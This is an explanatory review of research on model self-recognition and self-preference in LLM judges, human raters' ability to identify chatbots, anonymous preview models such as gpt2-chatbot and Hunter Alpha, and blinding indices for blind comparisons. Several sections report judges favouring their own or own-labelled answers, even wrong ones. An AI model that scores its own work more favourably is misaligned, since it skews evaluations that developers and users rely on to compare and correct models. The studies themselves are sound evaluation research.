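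The results carried over to other languages. Opus 5.5 also classified 1,188 opinion pieces in Bulgarian, French, Hindi, Japanese, Polish, Russian and Spanish. It named the right lab for 98.2% of those from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but only 15.8% of those from the other eight labs. By contrast, Modarres and colleagues' classifier lost most of its accuracy when it moved from English to Persian or Chinese. Frontier models are trained on large amounts of text in many languages, which may help them recognize Claude's style in several of them.

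Searches found no independent replication. The researchers have put their prompts online, so anyone with paid access to the same models could repeat the test, or run it on ordinary chat replies with known sources instead of stories.

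## Language-model judges and their own answers

Language models do much of the rating in blind comparisons because they can judge thousands of pairs cheaply. The problem is that the judge, unlike a human rater, may have written one of the two anonymous answers. If GPT-5 has to choose between its own answer and one by Claude, it may recognise its own even without the names.

Self-recognition is a model's ability to identify its own text, meaning text the same model produced in an earlier run. Self-preference is a tendency to favour that text. A model can favour its own text without recognising it, for example if it rates a certain kind of phrasing highly whoever wrote it. The judge has no memory of the earlier run, so without a label it can judge authorship only from the text.

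### What a label does to the scores

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested how telling a judge whose work it is scoring affects its scores. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, and did this 30 times. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7. No model wrote any text, so the judges had no writing style to recognise.

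For each judge, the researchers made 40 pairs of selections that the judge had scored almost equally without labels. Each pair had one selection by the judge and one by another model, and some selections were in more than one pair. The researchers then showed the judge each selection twice, once labelled "your own selection" and once labelled "another language model". Selections scored an average of about 4.9 under the "own" label and about 4.5 under the other, whichever model had made them. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label.

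Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score. The gap shrank to 0.003 points after the researchers left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores and adjusted for how good each model's selections were and how strict each judge was. Hiding the label therefore seems to have removed the bias in this task, but a judge might still recognise ordinary answers by their style.

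In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, by contrast, showing the models' names slightly weakened self-preference. But real names also carry reputations, whereas the labels in this experiment did not include model names.

### The 2024 experiment with news summaries

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) prompted much of the research on this question with *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarise 1,000 articles from each of two news collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. They then showed each model one of its own summaries next to one by another model or a person, and asked in separate prompts which summary it had written and which it preferred.

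GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time. The table shows the average probability each model gave its own summary, where 0.5 means no tendency either way. The third row shows GPT-3.5 after the researchers trained it to recognise its own summaries, using 500 articles from the same collection.

| Model | Recognition: XSUM | Recognition: CNN | Preference: XSUM | Preference: CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
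| GPT-4 | 0.672 | 0.747 | 0.705 | 0.912 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.535 | 0.481 | 0.582 | 0.431 |
| GPT-3.5 after training | 0.896 | 0.959 | 0.898 | 0.970 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.514 | 0.505 | 0.511 | 0.505 |

Training GPT-3.5 to recognise its own summaries also made it prefer them. Panickssery and colleagues took this as initial evidence that recognition causes preference.

In one of their control experiments, training GPT-3.5 to pick the longer of two CNN summaries lowered its recognition score on that collection to 0.169 and its preference score to 0.188. Both scores fell even though the training had nothing to do with authorship. A simpler explanation may be that the model learnt one way of choosing between two summaries and used it whatever the question was.

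The researchers also labelled the summaries with their sources. When they swapped the labels, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries fell from 0.73 to 0.32 on XSUM, but only from 0.94 to 0.89 on CNN. Something in the text of the CNN summaries evidently influenced GPT-4 more than the label did.

The quality of the summaries may explain this. GPT-4 was the strongest of the three models, and Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't control for quality.

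### "Did you write this code?"

In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) tested newer models on computer code, where a program can check whether an answer works. Five models, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast, wrote solutions and judged them. The problems came from three public collections of Python exercises: 257 from MBPP, 164 from HumanEval and 150 from DS-1000.

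In the simplest task, a judge saw one solution and had to say whether it had written it. A third of the solutions were its own. A judge that always said "no" would have an ordinary accuracy of 66.7%, so the researchers used balanced accuracy instead:

balanced accuracy = (share of "yes" on its own solutions + share of "no" on others' solutions) / 2

A judge that always says "yes" gets 100% on its own solutions and 0% on the others, so its balanced accuracy is 50%. So is that of a judge that always says "no". These are the MBPP results, in percent:

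| Judge | "Yes" to own code | "Yes" to others' code | Balanced accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 61.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 49.4 | 65.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88 | 80 | 53.8 | 42.5 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 76 | 72 | 51.9 | 43.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38 | 29 | 54.4 | 58.8 |

Claude Haiku had the highest ordinary accuracy, but only because it almost never answered "yes". Gemini had the lowest, though it was slightly better than Claude Haiku at distinguishing its own code from other code. GPT-5 never answered "yes" on any of the three collections, and sometimes declined to answer because it could not determine the author.

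Grok had the best result, 58.2% on DS-1000, where it answered "yes" for 89% of its own solutions and 72% of the others. This is probably a real but very weak signal.

### Choosing between two solutions

Accuracy ranged much higher and much lower when judges saw two MBPP solutions and had to pick their own. The table gives their accuracy in percent, where chance is 50%. The number in brackets shows how often the judge's own solution was longer.

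| Pair of models | First model as judge | Second model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude | 47.9 (67) | 31.5 (33) |
| GPT-5 and Gemini | 45.1 (47) | 50.0 (53) |
| GPT-5 and Grok | 81.9 (97) | 41.1 (2) |
| GPT-5 and DeepSeek | 78.8 (94) | 30.5 (6) |
| Claude and Gemini | 39.5 (25) | 64.1 (75) |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 83.9 (89) | 31.0 (11) |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 81.2 (95) | 29.3 (5) |

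A judge's accuracy rises with the number in brackets, with a correlation of 0.93 (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). Claude Haiku usually picked the longer solution when compared with either DeepSeek or GPT-5, which makes it seem good at recognising itself next to DeepSeek and bad at it next to GPT-5.

DeepSeek's results are the strongest evidence for this explanation. DeepSeek wrote short code, so if it could recognize its own style, it should have picked the shorter solution as its own. Instead it picked the longer one about two-thirds of the time and scored around 30%. All the judges except GPT-5 seem to have picked whichever solution was longer and better documented. GPT-5's choices probably depended on documentation rather than length, because it showed no preference for longer code when both solutions were documented.

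If both judges in a pair followed the same rule, they would always claim the same solution, and their accuracies would add up to 100%. The sums for the seven pairs in the table range from 79% (GPT-5 and Claude) to 123% (GPT-5 and Grok) and average 105%, or about 53% per judge. Most of the apparent self-recognition therefore disappears when both judges in each pair are counted.

### Naming another model's code

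The researchers also gave judges two solutions and the names of the models that wrote them, and asked which solution one of those models had written. The judge could be a third model. They ran 17 combinations of judge, pair and named model, using solutions from seven additional models.

The highest accuracy was 81.6%, for a Grok coding model that was shown one solution by Claude Haiku and one by DeepSeek and asked which was Claude's. Always choosing the longer solution would have been right 89.0% of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini was right 77.3% of the time when asked for Claude's solution but only 27.1% of the time when asked for DeepSeek's, because in nine pairs out of ten it chose the same solution for both questions.

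When GPT-5.3-Codex was asked which of two solutions came from Claude Opus 4.6 rather than Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, it was right 7.8% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It could tell the two styles apart but swapped their names, attributing the solution with a docstring (a description at the top of a function) to Claude. Opus included a docstring in only 7 of 257 solutions, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 98% of its solutions. The judge may have generalized to Opus from a Claude version that does write docstrings, or it may have attributed the more polished code to the model it rated as stronger.

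In an early version of this test, the prompt listed the authors' names in the same order as their solutions, so a judge could score well without recognising who wrote what. Eight of the ten runs scored between 86% and 99%. Barkhordar and Thapa noticed the mistake, discarded the runs and randomised the order of the names.

### Stripping the cues from the code

If judges rely on surface cues, they should lose their accuracy when those cues go. Barkhordar and Thapa wrote a program that deleted docstrings, comments and type hints (notes on what kind of data a function takes), standardised the layout and renamed variables to v0, v1 and so on. The five main models' solutions passed exactly as many tests as before. The researchers then repeated four of the self-recognition tests and trained a classifier on the same stripped code. These are the accuracies in percent:

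| Judge and other model | Judge, original code | Judge, stripped code | Classifier, stripped code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast | 81.9 | 45.2 | 93.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 | 31.5 | 35.3 | 95.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 | 50.0 | 45.3 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 | 30.5 | 56.5 | 93.1 |

GPT-5's accuracy fell to about chance and DeepSeek's rose to about chance, as expected if both had relied on the deleted cues. Claude Haiku stayed well below chance, probably because GPT-5's stripped code was still usually longer and Claude still tended to pick the longer solution as its own. The researchers also repeated eight of the tests with named models. Ten of the twelve total results were between 43.6% and 57.8%, and none of those ten was clearly different from chance.

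The classifier's results show that the stripped code still contained plenty of evidence of who wrote it. The judges just didn't use it.

The program removed all the cues at once, so the experiment can't show which one each judge had used. Code full of names like v0 may also look unlike anything a model has written, which could keep a judge from recognizing its own code even if it normally can. The ten results near chance are too imprecise to rule out a real effect, of up to 14 points in some cases.

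Most of the judges were also small or cheap models, and the MBPP solutions averaged only 7 to 20 lines. A stronger model with more text might do better. Detectors did better with long stories and articles, where they identified the lab behind the text.

In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that language models can recognize their own writing. They tested 21 models on four kinds of task, including conversation, summaries and code. The models also tended to claim whichever text they considered better, and recognition dropped below chance against much stronger rivals. But when the researchers estimated how each model would do against a rival with the same Arena score, the estimate was above 50% in 21 of 23 set-ups where the judge saw two texts. In 17 of those 21, the whole uncertainty range was above 50%.

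A single rule shared by all the models would not easily explain that result, because a rule that raised one model's score would lower another's. However, St. Amand and colleagues didn't control for length or correctness, so the result doesn't show what the models recognised.

### What a third judge adds

A judge may pick its own answer out of favouritism or because the answer is better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) points out that the rate at which a judge picks itself doesn't show which. Barkhordar and Thapa addressed this in their last task by having three models judge the same unlabelled solutions for quality.

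In the pairs by Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, Claude chose its own solution 75.2% of the time. That looks like strong favouritism until you see that DeepSeek chose Claude's solution 64.2% of the time. The difference between the two judges is

75.2 − 64.2 = 11.0 points

Comparing the two judges cancels out anything that leads both to favour Claude's code, including real quality. But the 11-point difference could come from Claude favouring its own code, DeepSeek favouring its own, or some of each. Gemini, the third judge, chose Claude's solution 63.4% of the time, which was 11.8 points less often than Claude did and within a point of DeepSeek's rate.

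The gap was just as large when both solutions passed the tests or both failed, so correctness didn't explain it. Claude's preference for documented code explains at least part of it. When only one solution had a docstring, Claude chose that one 84% of the time, though its instructions were to ignore such things unless they affected correctness. It also chose the documented solution 76% of the time when neither solution was its own. On stripped code, the favouritism disappeared. Claude chose its own solution 47.8% of the time, and Gemini chose Claude's 48.9% of the time.

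A third model used to check two others for self-bias has preferences of its own. When Claude was the third judge for Gemini and DeepSeek, it rated Gemini's code higher than Gemini did. Claude's preference for documentation probably explains why, by that standard, Gemini seemed biased against itself and DeepSeek seemed biased towards itself. Using several outside judges would be safer than using one.

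### Changing two words

If a judge does favour text that it recognises, small edits to its own answers might reduce that bias. Mahbub and Feng tested this on multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles, where each model gave an answer and a short reason. They looked at pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right, so any preference for its own answer was a mistake. Another model then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms.

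The table gives the results for four of the nine judges, in percent. The last two columns follow from the published accuracies.

| Judge | Recognised its own answer, before | After | Chose its own wrong answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 8.3 | 7.1 | 73.2 | 66.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 67.0 | 65.9 | 71.2 | 67.8 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76.2 | 72.9 | 71.7 | 68.6 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46.2 | 42.8 | 39.4 | 36.1 |

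Changing two words lowered recognition by one to three points and self-preference by three to seven. That is a decent effect for such a small edit, but three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time.

Thirty human raters compared 500 answers and found both versions equally good, so the edits don't seem to have made the answers worse. The edits also changed verdicts less when the judge had written neither answer. Across all pairs with one right answer, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges, but DeepSeek-V3's fell by 2.8 points.

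Mahbub and Feng conclude that the edits work mainly by making the judge's text harder to recognise. That is hard to believe for Mistral Small, whose self-preference fell the most even though it hardly ever recognised its own answer before the edits.

A more thorough disguise, in which the judge paraphrased the other model's answer so that both were in the judge's own style, increased recognition and self-preference instead of reducing them. With no difference in style, the judge apparently picked the answer it agreed with. A model that misunderstood the story when answering will probably misunderstand it again when judging, so this isn't really favouritism.

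Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found a neat way to test for that. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and measured

excess = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks the other model's wrong answer)

with the same competing answer in both cases. A judge that is merely bad at the question should do equally badly both times, giving an excess of about zero.

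In Mahbub and Feng's set-up, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answer 33.5% of the time, but the excess was −7.6 points. Qwen2.5 7B's excess was also negative. Only Llama 4 Scout still favoured itself, by 6.5 points instead of the original 35.3%. More of the effect remained on a set of open-ended requests where other models decided which answer was worse, with 11.9 points for Qwen2.5 32B and 22.9 for Gemma 2 9B.

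The paper's introduction attributes 89.6% of the self-preference in earlier studies to judges' uncertainty, but its abstract uses the same figure for the share of self-preference covered by the results that remained significant. Because the two descriptions differ, the individual results are safer to rely on than this figure.

An organiser can avoid much of the problem by not letting a model judge its own answers. Mahbub and Feng recommend this, along with a majority vote among several judges. This approach takes less work than disguising the text and doesn't alter the answers. But if all the judges rate long, well-documented answers higher, the vote will still favour the models that write them.

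## How well human raters recognise models

Few studies have asked people which language model wrote a text, although public rankings such as Arena's depend on human voters. In the most detailed test, from 2024, participants did no better than random guessing.

### Two tests of people

Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2024), in *M4GT-Bench*, asked PhD students and postdoctoral researchers in language processing to name the source of English texts, such as encyclopedia articles, scientific abstracts and answers from Reddit. The participants worked in four groups. Each group received 48 texts from four possible sources, one of which was human writing. Five of the texts came with the answers for practice, leaving 43 to classify. These are the published accuracies in percent, where chance is 25%:

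| Native language of the group | Possible sources | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | Human, davinci-003, ChatGPT, GPT-4 | 27.4 |
| Russian | Human, davinci-003, ChatGPT, GPT-4 | 24.8 |
| English | Human, Cohere, Dolly-v2, BLOOMz | 15.5 |
| Chinese | Human, Cohere, Dolly-v2, BLOOMz | 10.5 |

Overall accuracy was 21.2%, which Wang and colleagues describe as worse than random guessing. However, none of the four accuracy figures matches a whole number of right answers out of 43. The percentages in the "precision" column do match, at 12, 11, 9 and 7 right answers, or 39 out of 172 (22.7%). If those are the real scores, luck could easily explain the shortfall, since random guessing would produce 39 or fewer right answers about 27% of the time.

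Participants noticed that BLOOMz tended to repeat "YES" or "NO" at the end of a text, but their F1 score for identifying it was still only 0 in one group and 0.22 in the other. For the three OpenAI models, participants assumed that GPT-4 wrote the best texts and davinci-003 the worst, and guessed accordingly.

A trained classifier identified the right source out of seven 97.0% of the time, so the texts contained plenty of evidence. But the classifier had thousands of labelled examples, while the participants had about one per source. Its accuracy fell to 36.6% on scientific abstracts when it was trained only on other kinds of text.

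The test therefore shows that experts can't learn to recognise a model from one or two examples. Someone who has used ChatGPT and Claude every day for a year has seen far more examples, and today's chatbots may be easier or harder to tell apart than those of 2023.

Sun and colleagues, who built the five-chatbot classifier, also tried to tell two models apart themselves. They were right only 60% to 70% of the time, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and their classifier was right more than 97% of the time on every pair of chatbots.

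This is an informal result. The university doesn't say which two models the researchers compared, how many replies they read or how many people took part. With only 20 replies, someone guessing at random would score 70% or more about 6% of the time.

The researchers had also studied these models' habits professionally. Most visitors to a voting site would probably do worse on the same replies, though some heavy users might do better. So 60% to 70% is a reasonable first guess at an attentive expert's accuracy with two well-known chatbots, but a poor basis for estimating the average voter's.

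### Recognising machine text is a different skill

Far more research has tested whether people can tell machine-written text from human writing than whether they can tell which model wrote a text. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), for example, 1,054 participants read news texts and moved a slider between "certainly machine" and "certainly human", but were not asked to name a model. On average, they rated human and machine text about the same.

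The study isn't strong evidence even on its own question. About 98% of the texts came from machines, and the published counts are inconsistent. If 1,054 people had each judged at least five texts, they would have made over 5,000 judgments, but the published total is 2,318.

Experienced users can do much better. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) tested people who often write with language models on 300 articles, some by humans and the rest by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-Pro. The majority vote of five such users was wrong about only one article. An individual would normally score lower than the group.

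Neither result measures how well people can identify a particular model. In a blind pairwise comparison of chatbots, a machine wrote both replies, so being able to spot machine text doesn't help a rater tell which company's model wrote which reply. Practice with chatbots may well improve both skills, but the ability to identify models would have to be tested separately.

### gpt2-chatbot

People have also tried to identify models that companies tested in public without saying who made them. In these cases, users based their guesses mostly on things other than style.

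In late April 2024 a model called gpt2-chatbot appeared on Chatbot Arena. According to Willison (2024), in *My notes on gpt2-chatbot*, visitors could pick it from a menu and chat with it directly. So they could question it outside anonymous battles and ask whatever they thought would reveal its identity.

Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, asked the model "Who is Simon Willison?" and requested lists of past speakers at DjangoCon, a software conference. It gave more specific details than earlier models and seemed to make up less. He thought its answers were comparable to GPT-4 Turbo's and sometimes better. Willison (2024) guessed it was a preview of an OpenAI model, perhaps "GPT 4.5", because the improvement seemed too small for a GPT-5.

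Other clues did not come from the answers. GPT-2 was an early OpenAI model, so the codename pointed to the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that he had "a soft spot for gpt2". Axios' *Magical mystery chatbot is likely from OpenAI* (2024) also argued that models as capable as GPT-4 were rare and expensive, so they usually came from a few big companies. That argument relied only on the model's capability, which someone could have judged from a single benchmark score.

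Altman then told an audience at Harvard that gpt2-chatbot was not GPT-4.5. The link to OpenAI became clear about a week later, when an error message exposed details of the company's API, as Willison (2024) reported in *gpt2-chatbot confirmed as OpenAI*. Ars Technica later described gpt2-chatbot and two similarly named successors as test versions of GPT-4o.

Willison had therefore named the right lab but the wrong model, the same pattern as in the tests of frontier models on single texts. His reasoning about the version was sensible, but it depended on guessing what OpenAI would call its next release, which he could not have learned from the model's answers.

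### Hunter Alpha and Ox Alpha

Hunter Alpha, a free model, appeared on 11 March 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. No developer was named, and many people wrongly suspected that it was DeepSeek's next big release, being tested quietly.

Before the model was identified, Reuters' *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* reported that the chatbot had called itself a Chinese model trained mainly on Chinese text, and had given May 2025 as the point where its training data ended. Both clues fit DeepSeek, but neither was specific to it, since several Chinese companies were building large models. People were already waiting for DeepSeek's V4 model, which made DeepSeek an attractive guess.

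The following week, RTHK (2026) reported that Hunter Alpha was from Xiaomi, a company better known for phones and electric cars. TechRepublic's *Xiaomi Unmasks Mystery AI Model Behind DeepSeek Buzz* adds that it was an internal test version of MiMo-V2-Pro. Luo Fuli, a former DeepSeek researcher, led the team that built it. The published clues were about the model's country and training date, not its writing, so they don't show that users had noticed a resemblance to DeepSeek's models.

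Guesses about a later anonymous model, Ox Alpha, were even more scattered. *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* lists Zhipu, DeepSeek and Microsoft as suspects. One argument was based on how its benchmark score compared with that of Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Another was based on its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, which matched one of OpenAI's and so counted against a Chinese developer. A voter who sees only two finished replies can't check the benchmark score or the tokenizer.

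The same article says that DeepSeek's V4 debuted as "Hunter Alpha". That was the popular guess in March, but Xiaomi had already corrected it, so people can apparently remember an incorrect guess as fact.

### Why famous guesses don't give an accuracy rate

These cases don't give an accuracy rate because nobody collected all the guesses, including the wrong ones. Willison told Ars Technica that the whole internet was running "non-scientific 'vibe checks'" on gpt2-chatbot.

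With enough people guessing, some will be right by luck. If 1,000 users each picked one of ten labs at random, about 100 would name the right one, and those 100 would have the best reason to mention their guess afterwards.

Memory can exaggerate one person's record in the same way. Suppose someone guesses the source of 40 unnamed models and gets 10 right, or 25%. If they later remember all 10 successes but only 6 of the 30 mistakes, their record will seem to be 10 out of 16, or about 63%.

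People can also easily change what counts as a correct guess after the answer is known. The guess that gpt2-chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 named the right lab but the wrong model, so whether it counts as a success depends on which of the two was being asked for. A guess of "a Chinese lab" would have been right for Hunter Alpha. A proper test fixes the question and records every guess before anyone knows the answer.

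The models that make the news aren't a fair sample. Journalists wrote about gpt2-chatbot and Hunter Alpha because they were impressive and mysterious. A mediocre test model from a lesser-known company attracts few guesses and perhaps no news coverage.

### Asking raters what they guessed

The organiser of a blind comparison can measure how well the blinding worked by asking raters, after each vote, which model they think wrote each reply. The question has to come before the site reveals the names, and "don't know" should be an option.

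For years, medical researchers have often asked participants at the end of a trial to guess which treatment they received, because people who work it out may report different symptoms. In a typical trial, some participants get the real treatment and others get a placebo, a harmless imitation. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* lists the usual answer options as the treatment, the control (here, the placebo) and "I don't know". It also describes three ways to turn the answers into one number.

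One of them, Bang's blinding index, is simple. In the form given in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, it amounts to

index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all answers

The result is 1 if everyone guesses correctly, −1 if everyone guesses wrongly, and 0 if right and wrong guesses balance. Suppose that 100 raters say which of two models wrote a reply, and 55 are right, 25 are wrong and 20 don't know. The index is

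(55 − 25) / 100 = 0.30

If the 20 undecided raters had flipped a coin, about 10 would have been right, giving 65 right and 35 wrong. The difference would still be 30. An index of 0.30 therefore corresponds to 65% accuracy when everyone has to guess, and in general

index = 2 × accuracy − 1

By this formula, the 60% to 70% that Sun and colleagues managed would be an index of 0.20 to 0.40.

Whether 0.30 is acceptable depends on the threshold used. A review of acupuncture trials, *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?*, classified a group as unblinded from 0.2 upwards, so the 100 answers would fail by that standard. A chiropractic trial, *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain's extended triple-network*, accepted anything up to 0.30 as successful blinding, which the same answers would just meet.

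The uncertainty is also large with so few raters. If their answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.47. With 1,000 raters and the same proportions, it would run from 0.25 to 0.35.

One reason to prefer this index to an older one by James is that James's index gives "don't know" answers a lot of weight as evidence of good blinding. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* explains that people may say "don't know" because they want to seem balanced, even if they have a fairly good idea of the answer. An organiser could ask these raters a second question, for their best guess, and check whether the guesses beat chance.

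### Guesses that aren't recognition

A high index doesn't always mean that people recognised anything. *Field Assessment of a Novel Household-Based Water Filtration Device*, a trial in the Democratic Republic of Congo, shows why researchers calculate it separately for each group:

| What the household had | Guessed real | Guessed placebo | Don't know | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real filter | 97 | 2 | 0 | 0.96 |
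| Placebo | 74 | 17 | 2 | −0.61 |

The trial's published figure for the placebo group is −0.63, which leaves out the two "don't know" answers. Most households assumed that their filter was real, whichever kind they had, so the 0.96 does not mean that blinding failed completely. Of the households with a real filter, 98% thought it was real, compared with 80% of those with a placebo, and this 18-point difference is better evidence of recognition.

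Chatbot raters could easily guess one model more often, regardless of which model wrote the reply. If they answer "ChatGPT" for 80% of ChatGPT's replies and 80% of Claude's, Bang's index is 0.60 for ChatGPT and −0.60 for Claude. The average is correctly zero, because their answers don't depend on who wrote the reply. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* similarly objects that Bang's index assumes well-blinded people choose both options equally often, although prior beliefs can favour one of them.

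A rater's opinion of the two answers can also influence the guess. Suppose someone believes Claude is the best chatbot and always attributes the better reply to it. If this person prefers Claude's reply 65% of the time, they will be right 65% of the time and have an index of 0.30 without recognising Claude's style. The participants who ranked OpenAI's models by assumed quality reasoned this way. An organiser can detect this by checking whether raters still identify Claude when they prefer the other reply.

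With more than two candidates, the formula needs a correction, because random guesses are then mostly wrong. For k equally likely candidates, each wrong guess should count for only 1/(k − 1):

adjusted index = (correct − wrong / (k − 1)) / all answers

With five candidates, 100 random guesses give about 20 right and 80 wrong, and 20 − 80/4 = 0, as it should be.

Asking raters to name the model may change how they vote, because those who expect the question may start looking for clues. It would be sensible to ask only some raters, or to ask only about the last pair in a session.

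*The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool*, a checklist for medical studies that evaluate chatbots, recommends checking whether the blinding worked, for example by asking evaluators if they could identify the AI's answer. This tests whether evaluators can tell AI answers from human ones, but the same method works for testing whether they can tell which model wrote an answer.

*Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia* removed the names of three models but used the same letter for each model across all 40 questions. It acknowledges that this was "model-name blinding rather than complete style blinding".

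If each model keeps the same letter for every question, a rater can combine weak clues from many replies. In a choice between two models, a rater who is right about 65% of the time on single replies would be right about 97% of the time by taking the majority of 39 guesses, if the errors were independent. Real errors wouldn't be independent, so the gain would be smaller. Changing the letters for every question would stop raters from combining clues this way.

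*A Comparative Evaluation of Three Large Language Models for Parent‐Centered Questions* randomised the order of the replies so that the two psychiatrists rating them couldn't infer the source from patterns. Random order stops a rater from learning that the first answer is always ChatGPT's, but it doesn't hide recognisable wording or layout.

### When recognition changes a vote

A rater can recognise Claude and still vote for the better answer. Recognition distorts a comparison only if it affects the vote, so the size of the distortion depends on how often raters recognise the model and how much this changes their votes.

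Suppose that models A and B are equally good, and that a rater who believes a reply is A's votes for it 60% of the time instead of 50%. The belief is worth 10 points. With 55% correct guesses, 25% wrong ones and 20% "don't know", the correct guesses help A and the wrong ones help B, so A's share of the vote becomes

50 + 10 × (0.55 − 0.25) = 53%

The difference in brackets is the blinding index, so under these assumptions the distortion is the effect of the name multiplied by the index. If the name has no effect, even perfect recognition causes no distortion. If the index is zero, the raters' loyalties cancel out, although raters may still favour a style. The formula probably overstates the distortion a little, because a hesitant guess should sway people less than a name printed above the reply.

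Researchers can measure the effect of a name by showing the same text under different names. The clearest example, *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), used ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as judges instead of people. The judges compared texts by all three models with no labels, true labels and false labels. Claude's text had a preference score of 60% under its own name in one comparison, and 18.48% when it was labelled "Gemini".

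That is a large effect for a label, since Claude wrote the text both times. But even without labels, Gemini's own text received only 7% to 12% from the other two judges, so its name wasn't the only reason for the judges' low opinion of its answers.

True names had a much smaller effect in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, where they reduced the model judges' preference for their own answers by only about 8%, from 1.24 places in the ranking to 1.15. The two results are compatible because a true name usually agrees with the style a judge is already responding to, while a false name conflicts with it.

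Neither experiment shows how a human voter would respond to the name "Claude" or "Gemini". People may have stronger or weaker brand loyalties than these judges.

A public website comes close to testing whether people can recognise models. Visitors choose between unlabelled replies from GPT-5 and GPT-4o over several rounds and then learn which model they favoured, according to VentureBeat's *this website lets you blind test gpt 5 vs gpt 4o*. Someone who thought they preferred GPT-4o can check whether their votes agree.

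The site records only preferences, so its data can't show whether a GPT-4o fan recognised the model or just liked its replies. Showing some visitors the true names, some swapped names and some no names would measure the effect of the brand. Asking the last group to guess which model wrote each reply would measure how much of that effect could influence a blind vote.
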